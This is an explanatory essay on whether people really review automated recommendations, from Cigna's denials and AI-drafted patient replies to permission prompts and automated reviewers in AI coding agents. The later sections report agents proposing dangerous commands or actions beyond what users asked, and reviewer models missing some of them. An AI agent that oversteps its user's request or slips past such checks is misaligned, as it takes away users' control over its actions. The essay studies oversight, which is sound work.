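By August 2026 two patients remained as plaintiffs. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) records that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and that a second class action about PxDx was under way in Connecticut. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October the California plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million members. Written arguments on that request were due to run into March 2027, and the court had set the trial for November 2027.

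### Laws on who reviews a denial

The California provision in the lawsuit specifies who may deny care but not how that person must review a claim. Newer state laws also regulate the review. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers' artificial intelligence, algorithms and other software tools from denying care on grounds of medical necessity, and requires a clinician to consider the patient's medical history and circumstances. Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each medical necessity denial individually and to exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

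Neither law regulates the sign-off screen, sets a minimum time per claim, or requires that paying be as easy as denying. An insurer may still show its doctors a list of claims already marked for denial, with a button to approve the denials. Arizona's requirement of individual review is hard to reconcile with signing 50 denials in 10 seconds, but an insurer could technically comply by showing the same claims one at a time, each with its own Deny button, and a doctor could click through them almost as fast. To distinguish this from real review, a regulator would need the kind of records that reporters found at Cigna, showing how long each doctor spent and whether the doctor opened the file.

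## Experiments that plant errors in AI suggestions

Time records can show that a Cigna doctor didn't read a claim, but not whether she would have spotted a mistake if she had. Testing that requires knowing which recommendations are wrong, which an override log doesn't record. The scoring fault in Allegheny County happened to reveal some wrong recommendations, but experimenters plant errors among the suggestions that people review.

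Suppose a researcher sets the pre-filled priority in 100 files at the invented benefits office and makes 10 of them wrong. Two caseworkers then work through the same files:

| | First caseworker | Second caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong priorities overridden | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Right priorities overridden | 0 of 90 | 10 of 90 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |

Both caseworkers have the same override rate in the log, but the researcher can score every acceptance as right or wrong and see that only the first caseworker was useful as a check. She still can't tell whether the second caseworker's mistakes were friction acceptances. To find out, she would also have to vary how much work an override takes.

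### Four bad drafts among eighteen

Many clinics now use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and a doctor can edit each draft before sending it. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 such drafts. Four contained serious errors: one misspelt a drug name, one gave outdated Covid-19 vaccination advice, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

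In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, the 20 doctors missed an average of two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error. Only five noticed the ketoacidosis, and only one caught and corrected all four errors.

Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that counted every edited draft as an override would record those replies as evidence of careful review.

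The doctors probably didn't notice most of the errors they missed, either because they skimmed the drafts or because the drafts led them to the wrong answer. The effort of making corrections is a poor explanation, since fixing a drug name takes a few keystrokes and a doctor who recognised ketoacidosis is unlikely to leave the child untreated to avoid writing a new reply. It is uncertain how much the drafts contributed, because some doctors might also have missed the ketoacidosis when writing a reply from scratch. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

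*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. If every rating took the same work to enter, most of the drop in accuracy was induced agreement, and experience only partly protected against it.

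### How often clinicians use the drafts

In hospitals that have introduced AI-drafted replies, clinicians ignore most of them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 healthcare professionals in a New York health system used the drafts 19.4% of the time. The rate rose from 12% to 20% after changes to the AI's instructions. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists pilots with rates of 12%, 17.5% and 20%. In the pilot with a 17.5% rate, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

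That is far below the 35% to 45% of doctors who sent faulty drafts unedited in the simulation. But Biro and colleagues asked the doctors to review and edit the drafts, whereas clinicians at work can ignore a draft and write their own reply. The simulation is therefore a better guide to how doctors handle drafts they decide to use than to how many faulty drafts reach patients.

Clinicians may leave AI drafts unused because they find them unhelpful, so low use doesn't show that they are good at catching errors. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports on a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, in which drafts often missed the clinical context. A doctor who rejects a draft because it is vague may still accept a specific, confidently worded one that is wrong.

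A Dutch academic hospital used a screen that put little pressure on clinicians to accept AI drafts. Clinicians saw the patient's message and the draft, then chose to start from the draft or from a blank reply. They couldn't send a draft directly. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) analysed 919 replies by 100 clinicians. The clinicians started from the draft in 58% of cases, but in most of those they kept less than 10% of it. Only 227 replies, about a quarter of the total, kept more.

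Those 227 replies took a median of 153 seconds, compared with 157 for replies that began blank, so turning down the draft added almost no time. The choice must have depended on other things, such as how well the drafts suited the work. Neurologists started from the draft in 95% of replies and oncologists in 21%, although both used the same screen and the AI had the same instructions.

The estimate that only a quarter of replies relied on the draft may be too low. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues also used a second measure of overlap, which showed a median word match of 58% for replies that had supposedly discarded the draft, compared with 16% for replies that began blank. Some clinicians may have rewritten the draft but kept much of its wording, including any mistakes.

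### Making people supply the right answer

Among these experiments, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) most directly tests how the effort required to override a suggestion affects what people do. The researchers recruited 2,784 people in the US through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. None of the hospital studies of default orders tested the same order on screens that required different amounts of work to override, but this experiment came very close to doing so.

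The participants checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. On each screen, they saw a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and judged whether the figure was correct. Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong. Some incorrect suggestions gave a figure for the wrong year or the wrong type of emissions, some contained a mistyped or invented number, and others broke a rule explained at the bottom of the screen.

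Everyone saw the same ten tables. Beck and colleagues randomly varied three things, giving eight groups in all:

- **Work after a rejection:** some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right one.
- **First impression:** the first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- **Bonus:** half the participants could win an extra £0.75 by finishing in the most accurate 10%. The basic payment for the task was £1.95.

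The researchers scored only the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right. Participants who had to enter the right figure accepted more of the wrong suggestions, as one would expect if some noticed an error but didn't want the extra work. But they also accepted more of the right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%.

Beck and colleagues don't state in the text how much more often participants accepted wrong suggestions, but the accuracy figures limit how large the increase could be. Accuracy rose by two percentage points over seven tables, which is 0.14 of a table per person. If participants accepted 3 percentage points more of the four wrong suggestions, they would have lost 0.12 of a table on those and must have gained about 0.26 on the three right ones. Their rate of mistaken rejections would then have fallen by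 almost 9 points, three times as much as their rate of missed errors rose.

In the abstract of the journal version, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) emphasise the missed errors, but the drop in mistaken rejections seems to have been at least as important. In a regression that adjusted for participants' age, attitudes and other characteristics, requiring them to give the right figure still reduced total and mistaken rejections, but accuracy no longer differed. The researchers say participants had a weak tendency to leave errors unreported to avoid work.

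The extra step may also have made participants check their objections, because they had to find the right figure in the table before they could enter it. A participant who found the same number that the AI gave would learn that her objection was mistaken and withdraw it. This would reduce mistaken rejections without any friction acceptance, but it can't explain why people accepted more wrong suggestions. Those extra acceptances are the experiment's best evidence of friction, though some may have come from people who suspected an error but couldn't work out the right figure.

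The difficulty of the errors mattered far more than this extra work. Participants caught 82% of the mistyped or invented numbers and about 77% of the figures from the wrong year or type of emissions, but only 31% of the errors that broke a rule. One suggestion, for BlackBerry, was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. The scored tables included only three correct suggestions, so one confusing suggestion can strongly affect the rate of mistaken rejections.

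Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference. In the earlier model, a bonus raises L, the loss from accepting a wrong answer, so it should have made people willing to do more work. But this was a weak test, because with one winner in ten the bonus was worth an average of 7.5 pence, and no bonus can help someone who doesn't understand the table. The small effect of the first three suggestions is harder to explain, because people who had just seen three wrong answers in a row had good reason to be suspicious. Three tables may be too few to change someone's opinion of an AI, or participants may have judged each table separately.

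Participants' attitudes towards AI predicted their results better than their age or sex did. About 1,200 of them had completed a survey on automation a week earlier, and the more sceptical ones caught more errors and were more accurate. But four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, so rejecting everything would have scored 57% and accepting everything 43%. Being readier to reject suggestions would therefore have helped sceptics even if they were no better at telling right figures from wrong ones. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong, the same readiness could make them less accurate than enthusiasts.

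Because everyone saw suggestions, the experiment can't show how many errors people would have made on their own, so it can't measure induced agreement. Ten screens may also be too few for the extra work to become tiresome. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct those the first group rejects. Reviewers would then create no extra work for themselves by rejecting a suggestion.

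### Noticing a difference and being ready to say yes

The sceptics' results mix sensitivity with the criterion. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, can separate them. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell one kind of case from another, such as a wrong figure from a right one. The criterion is how much evidence she needs before she says yes. Someone with a low criterion catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms.

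Let H be the share of real cases where a person correctly says yes, and F the share of other cases where she says yes by mistake. The function Z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then:

- sensitivity = Z(H) – Z(F)
- criterion = –½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

In another invented example, two caseworkers look for urgent files:

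| | Urgent files flagged (H) | Other files flagged (F) | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First caseworker | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Second caseworker | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | –0.5 |

They are equally good at recognising urgency, but the second needs less evidence to flag a file. If "yes" means "this suggestion is wrong", having to enter a replacement figure in the emissions experiment seems mainly to have raised participants' criterion. They said yes less often, both when the suggestion was wrong and when it was right. The effort of overriding has the same effect in the earlier model, where it changes how sure a person has to be before acting but not how well she spots errors.

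Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used this method to test the effect of displaying a recommendation. Their 290 UK participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. The puzzles included misleading words, and the AI's help was right 70% of the time. One group had no help. Three groups saw a recommendation, either by itself, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence and its uncertainties but saw no recommendation.

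The recommendations lowered the criterion but did not significantly affect sensitivity. Compared with no help, a recommendation alone lowered the criterion by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from those with no help, though they took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people given only a recommendation. Overall accuracy was about the same in every group.

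Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" because an accuracy score wouldn't reveal it. In a criminal investigation, a lower criterion could mean more false accusations even if the total number of mistakes stayed the same. But the participants without help were extremely cautious, with an estimated criterion of 1.16. At a sensitivity of 1, they would recognise about 25% of the themes that were present and wrongly report 5% of those that weren't. Lowering the criterion by 0.19 would raise these rates to about 32% and 7%. Whether this is a bias or an improvement depends on how much worse a false alarm is than a miss, which can't be determined from the puzzles.

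The lower criterion also doesn't measure how often people obeyed the AI, because "yes" meant that the theme was present, which could agree or disagree with the recommendation. The advantage of exploring evidence without a recommendation is uncertain, since that group's criterion was 0.09 lower than with no help, about half the shift from a plain recommendation.

Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because knowledge of the task predicted sensitivity but not the criterion. However, their participants were members of the public, and knowing a lot about word puzzles is very different from reading mammograms for a living. The radiologists' results suggest that professional experience helps when a suggestion is wrong.

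### Deciding before the answer appears

Another design makes users commit to a provisional decision before they see the AI's answer. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, summarise earlier experiments in which this and similar delays made people less likely to accept recommendations, whether right or wrong. Deciding first can therefore protect people from bad advice but also make them reject some good advice. Users also found such systems less useful.

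People with little time tend to stick with whichever answer came first. In an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, participants saw an AI's prediction at the start and moved further from wrong predictions when they had more time. Cao and colleagues instead showed the AI's recommendation after participants had made an initial decision, and extra time made them more willing to switch to the AI's answer. A first decision can therefore act much like a default. Having users decide before they see the AI's answer anchors them on their own answer instead, which is an improvement only if their first answers tend to be better than the AI's.

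Having people decide before they see the recommendation can also slow them down. Swaroop and colleagues found that under time pressure, people responded faster when they saw the recommendation first, with similar accuracy. None of the participants in these three experiments were experts in the tasks, which ranged from estimating counts to selecting medication.

Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 clinicians from six healthcare organisations on simulated cases of badly injured children. The clinicians had limited time to decide whether each of 12 patients needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. They were more likely to be right with an AI summary and recommendation than with no AI support, even though some recommendations were wrong. The summary alone didn't significantly improve accuracy over no support, but its results also didn't differ significantly from those of the summary with a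 recommendation.

Clinicians saw the recommendation only at the end of each case, much as Allegheny County's screeners learn about a family before they see its score. By then many clinicians had made a preliminary decision, and some used the recommendation to check their reasoning. This may be why occasional wrong recommendations did so little damage, but the experiment can't show that they would have done more damage if they had appeared earlier, because it never tested that timing.

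### More errors than people meet at work

Planting enough errors to measure in a short session means making the AI unusually unreliable:

| Experiment | Wrong suggestions among those scored | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients | 4 of 18 | 22% |
| Mammograms | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Emissions figures | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| Word puzzles | Set by the AI's 70% accuracy | 30% |

Real error rates vary, but in one simulation that Hu and colleagues reviewed, about 7% of GPT-4's draft replies to cancer patients' messages risked severe harm or death. Newer models may do better.

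A lower error rate means fewer chances for harm, but it may make people worse at catching the errors that remain. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors' attention slipped because most of the drafts were fine. If so, a system with one bad draft in a hundred could lead doctors to miss more than two-thirds of the bad ones. Even if they missed every one, only 1% of the drafts they accepted would be faulty. If a doctor in the simulation accepted all 14 good drafts and two-thirds of the bad ones, about 16% of the drafts she accepted would be faulty.

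As with the taxi tips, the size of the friction effect doesn't carry over directly to a workplace. A participant checking emissions figures loses almost nothing by accepting a wrong one, so even a few seconds of extra work could deter her from correcting it. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed over 100 studies in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* and warn that results from artificial tasks may not carry over to real ones. The emissions task was realistic, but its participants weren't trained for it and had no lasting responsibility for the result.

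Planting an error also requires a question with a known right answer. Nobody can say for certain whether a patient should have had 10 pills or 12, or whether an investigation would have helped a particular family. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara gave AI suggestions to people labelling text in tasks with several plausible answers. The suggestions made the labellers more confident but no faster. For judgements like these, a researcher can compare people who saw a suggestion with people who didn't, but can't mark an individual acceptance as a mistake.

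## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

Software developers who use coding agents have much the same task as the participants in these experiments, spotting an occasional bad suggestion among many good ones. A coding agent is an AI system that programs on its own, editing files and running commands on the developer's computer. Before some of these actions, it stops and shows a permission prompt. The developer can accept the proposed action by approving it or override the agent by refusing.

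### What the developer can choose

In Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, a prompt might show a command with the description "Run the test suite" and ask whether to proceed. Actions that only read information, such as listing files, usually go ahead without a prompt. In manual mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, the developer can usually respond in four ways:

| Response | What the developer does | What happens next |
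|---|---|---|
| Approve once | Selects "Yes" | The action runs, and the next one like it brings up another prompt |
| Approve from now on | Selects "Yes, and don't ask again" | The action runs, and similar ones skip the prompt (for commands, in later sessions on the same project too; for file edits, until the session ends) |
| Refuse | Selects "No" | The agent stops and waits |
| Refuse with instructions | Moves to "No", presses Tab and types a comment | The agent receives the comment and carries on |

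Refusing an agent's request takes no more clicks than approving it. If the developer ignores the prompt, the action doesn't run, so strictly speaking the default is refusal. But refusing creates more work afterwards, because the developer has to work out what the agent should do instead and tell it, whereas after selecting "Yes" she can go back to what she was doing.

The choices for future actions are less balanced, because the prompt offers a standing approval, which lets similar actions run without asking, but no standing refusal. To refuse a kind of action permanently, the developer has to open a settings screen and add a rule. A doctor at Cigna could approve a batch of existing denials with one click, but a standing approval covers commands the agent hasn't proposed yet.

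In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a sandbox limits which files and networks the agent can reach, and a separate approval policy determines when it must ask for permission, according to OpenAI. Under the "on-request" policy, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks only when it needs to go outside. A developer's total effort therefore depends more on how many prompts appear than on how many clicks each one takes.

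### What the approval rates count

Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but gives no sample size, period or definition of an accepted prompt. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the rate at 97%, again without a sample size. Anthropic published both figures itself, in posts promoting a feature that replaces the prompts.

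The override rate would be 7% by the first figure and 3% by the second. Developers may have become less careful, the agent's proposals may have improved, or Anthropic may have counted different prompts.

Neither figure includes the many actions that ran without a prompt. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. One click on "don't ask again" may replace hundreds of later approvals, but it appears in the log at most once.

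### Harmless actions or unread prompts

A 97% approval rate could mean that nearly everything the agent proposes is harmless and wanted. Most commands in a programming session are routine, and the developer has asked for the work. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approved 99.1% of Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox in a sample of the company's internal use. But the sample consisted of requests that users had approved, so it may leave out some of the worst ones.

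The other possibility is that developers have stopped reading the prompts. The approval rate barely helps distinguish the two possibilities, because dangerous commands are rare. If one prompt in 200 is dangerous, the approval rates of a developer who refuses only the dangerous commands and one who approves everything will differ by just half a percentage point.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The plan rejections show that users do object when they see a problem, but the gap is weak evidence that they ignore the smaller prompts. The agent is most likely to have misunderstood the task when it presents a plan, and rejecting a plan is a normal way to revise it. Once developers have approved a good plan, they have less reason to refuse the individual steps.

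In a planted-error experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command that would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

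Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic presents this as people getting worse as sessions grow longer. That is plausible, but testers who click quickly would also reach more prompts, and Anthropic doesn't explain in the post how the vendor chose when to show the command. Fatigue within the session also can't explain most of the failures, since testers missed about 83% of the commands even early on. They may already have had a habit of approving prompts, or may not have understood the command. They also had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects.

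Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and they did worse than the doctors who checked drafted replies to patients, which fits the earlier suggestion that people miss more errors when errors are rare. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people on an agent for everyday tasks such as email and travel, where 7 of 18 proposed actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who were asked to approve or reject every action let through 40% of the unrequested ones. They had no software background, but the prompts described each action in plain language, and some of the unrequested actions, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, were fairly harmless.

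### What developers say they do

Independent surveys suggest that careful reading and careless approval are both common. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that approving everything by hand defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

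Many of these developers seem to ration their attention. In the same survey, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. The earlier model predicts this, since L is larger for a deletion than for a test run. Rationing attention works only if the developer can recognise a dangerous request at a glance. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

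Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figures for each type were lower, ranging from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Approving an action without close review can still involve reading the prompt.

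Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review permission prompts carefully. Among those who said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other respondents, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about half of respondents said they review most or all of the code carefully, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with what agents produce.

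Respondents who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those aware of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported knowing of none. Wu and colleagues found that the gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. But the survey can't show that awareness causes carelessness, and developers who read about incidents may be more honest about their habits.

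### Interrupting instead of refusing

A developer can also supervise an agent by watching it work and stopping it when it goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, used millions of interactions across Claude Code and Anthropic's public API to track both this kind of supervision and automatic approval. The Decoder's *ai agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions.

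According to jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study, both measures rose with experience:

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 or more sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn is the work the agent does after one message from the user. These figures, again, come from a company reporting on its own product. The analysis of automatic approval covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, according to The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces the study. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by February must have averaged about five a day, so the experienced group consists of very heavy users, who may have differed from the others from the start. According to the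 same text, the product requires manual approval by default, so part of the rise may come from people switching to the setting they had wanted all along.

The two trends are compatible because interruption takes over the job of refusal. A developer who approves every step can stop the agent by selecting "No". If she turns automatic approval on, she no longer gets that chance and has to interrupt. An invented developer shows what this does to the log:

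| | First month | Sixth month |
|---|---|---|
| Actions by the agent | 200 | 1,000 |
| Permission prompts | 200 | 20 |
| Refusals | 6 | 0 |
| Interruptions | 2 | 25 |
| Override rate per prompt | 3% | 0% |
| Refusals and interruptions per 100 actions | 4 | 2.5 |

A user's override rate can fall to zero while she still corrects the agent regularly, so a zero rate doesn't show complete acceptance. Her interruption rate doesn't measure only disagreement either, since she may interrupt to add a detail she forgot.

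Interruptions also catch different problems from refusals. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 51% said it had changed more than they had requested, and only 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching works well for mistakes that develop over several minutes, but a deletion may finish before anyone can react, so interrupting is a poor substitute for reading a prompt before that kind of action.

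### Fewer prompts and automated review

Each prompt takes time even when the developer agrees, so frequent prompts give developers a reason to turn the check off. Companies have therefore tried to reduce the number of prompts, for example by using a sandbox, which lets the agent act freely where it can do little damage. Anthropic says sandboxing cuts Claude Code's prompts by 84%, a figure cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The protection depends on someone setting the sandbox's limits correctly.

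People who see fewer prompts don't necessarily answer them more carefully. Yan had a second group set a rule in advance (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 in the group that approved every action individually, but they blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in that group. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected, but the experiment compared whole designs, so it can't show why they blocked fewer.

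Automated review sends requests to a second AI model, which passes few or none of the safe ones to the user. The companies have published error rates for their own reviewers:

| Reviewer and test | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 10,000 real actions from staff sessions | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Anthropic, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| Anthropic, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
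| OpenAI, artificial cases of an agent overstepping | Missed 9.7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use but the least precise. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test leaves out actions that nobody noticed. In its engineering post, Anthropic says automated review is better for people who had switched prompts off, but arguably worse for those who check every action carefully.

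By August, Anthropic was arguing that few people check that carefully. Besides the experiment with paid testers, it compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with automated review. Users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm, so this comparison is weaker than the experiment. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

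Automated review also changes what an override rate measures. In an illustrative example from Trębacz and colleagues, an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 720 fall outside the sandbox and would bring up a prompt in manual mode. The automated reviewer approves 713 of these and refuses 7. After four of the refusals the agent finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops and asks the user. Suppose the user would refuse two of those three actions and approve the other 718. Her override rate would be 0.3% in manual mode (2 of 720) and 67% with automated review (2 of 3), although she objects to the same two actions. As with the drug alerts that clinicians dismiss, the rate depends heavily on which cases the software shows her.

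## Tests that separate friction from agreement

A coding agent's log, like a hospital's or a job centre's, records that a user accepted a recommendation but not why. To find out, an organisation has to change what some users see or re-examine some of the cases they accepted. Six tests do this:

| Test | What the organisation does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random default | Pre-selects A in some cases and B in others | How far choices follow the default |
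| Active choice | Hides the recommendation and pre-selects nothing | What users choose unaided |
| Equal effort | Shows the recommendation but makes A and B equally easy to choose | What users prefer after seeing the recommendation |
| Judgement first | Records the user's answer, then shows the recommendation | Who changes their answer |
| Planted errors | Inserts recommendations it knows are wrong | How often users catch a mistake |
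| Second review | Gives a random sample of accepted cases to another reviewer | How often someone else would decide differently |

### One recommendation on three screens

Active choice and equal effort are most useful together, as an invented example shows. An office's software recommends option A in each of 3,000 files. The office randomly assigns every file to one of three screens and counts how often staff choose A:

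| Screen (invented figures) | Chose A |
|---|---|
| A recommended and pre-selected; B takes a menu, a reason and a sign-off | 95% |
| A recommended; one click for either option | 75% |
| No recommendation; one click for either option | 60% |

Staff choose A 60% of the time without help. Showing the recommendation adds 15 points, and pre-selecting A while adding steps for B adds another 20. In every 100 files on the original screen, the 95 acceptances therefore consist of:

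- 60 cases of unaided agreement
- 15 cases of induced agreement
- 20 friction acceptances

The log for the original screen shows a 5% override rate, but staff would override the recommendation in 25% of files if that took no extra work.

The split depends on the three sets of files being alike, which random assignment ensures only if there are enough files. With 1,000 files per screen, the margin of error is about 4 points on the induced agreement and 3 on the friction acceptance. With 100 per screen, the margins are about 13 and 10 points, too wide to tell the office much. The real margins are wider than these because files handled by the same person aren't independent.

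The calculation also assumes that the recommendation never leads anyone to reject A. If it led 20 people in every 100 to choose A and 5 to reject it, the net gain would still be 15, but there would be 55 cases of unaided agreement and 20 of induced agreement.

The 20 points are an upper estimate of the effect of effort alone, because removing the pre-selection also removes the endorsement it implies. Staff may read a filled-in "A" as firmer advice than a line of text, or accept it without looking when an empty field would have made them think. The office could add a screen that keeps A pre-selected but lets staff finish the file with one click on either button. If 82% chose A there, 7 of the 20 points would come from the pre-selection and 13 from the extra steps.

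The shares may also depend on the order of subtraction. In *Defaults and Decisions*, for example, the two costs kept passengers on the tip menu only in combination. To check, the office could add a screen that pre-selects A and keeps the extra steps for B but doesn't mention a recommendation. If 85% chose A there, the pre-selection and extra steps would add 25 points without a recommendation and 20 with one.

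None of these screens is expensive to build, but hiding a good recommendation leads to worse decisions on some files during the test. An office might accept that when choosing the order in which to answer letters, but not when setting drug doses.

### Equally easy buttons on cookie banners

*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) reports a large equal-effort test of the banners that ask website visitors to accept tracking cookies. US volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly showed them one of six banner designs on each new site. The baseline design made "accept all", "reject all" and the settings menu equally easy to reach. During ordinary browsing, people shown that banner accepted everything in 61% of their choices, so most acceptance didn't depend on friction.

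On cookie banners, hiding the reject button behind an extra click reduced rejections by 9.4% in ordinary browsing and by 17.8% on sites the researchers asked people to visit. Changing only the banner's appearance had a much smaller effect. Listing "accept all" first raised acceptance by up to 3.8%, and greying out the alternatives by less than 2%. Cookie banners don't offer expert advice, though, so a pre-selected answer from a trusted system could have a larger effect.

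The study also found acceptances that fit none of the three categories. Many people closed the banner without choosing. On most US websites this accepts the cookies, but 52.2% of participants believed it rejected them. A log would record an acceptance from people who thought they had refused. An office with an opt-out design can easily check for this misunderstanding by asking staff what happens if they do nothing.

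### Switching the default and checking single decisions

In a random-default test, the office pre-selects A in half the files and B in the other half. If staff choose A in 95% of the first group and 40% of the second, the default determines the outcome in up to 55% of cases. This is good evidence that the default matters, but it can't replace the 20 points above, because it counts people the default keeps on B as well as those it keeps on A. The test also assumes that staff don't notice the switching and start to distrust the field. Its main drawback is that someone gets the worse default, so it suits choices where either setting is acceptable, such as the default pill counts that two California emergency departments changed every four weeks.

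These comparisons all describe groups, but recording a judgement first shows what happened in a particular file. In the invented office, staff would initially enter B in 40 of every 100 files. If the final screen made both options equally easy to choose, they would switch to A in 15 of those files and keep B in 25. On the original screen they would end up with A in 35, and nobody could tell the 15 files where they had changed their minds from the 20 where they still preferred B but accepted A because it was easier.

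Staff have to take the first answer seriously. If they know a recommendation is coming, they may enter anything, which would exaggerate how often the recommendation changes their minds. Others may defend an answer only because they have already given it, as people did in some experiments on deciding first. Since staff have to decide each file twice, an office would probably want to do this in only a few per cent of files.

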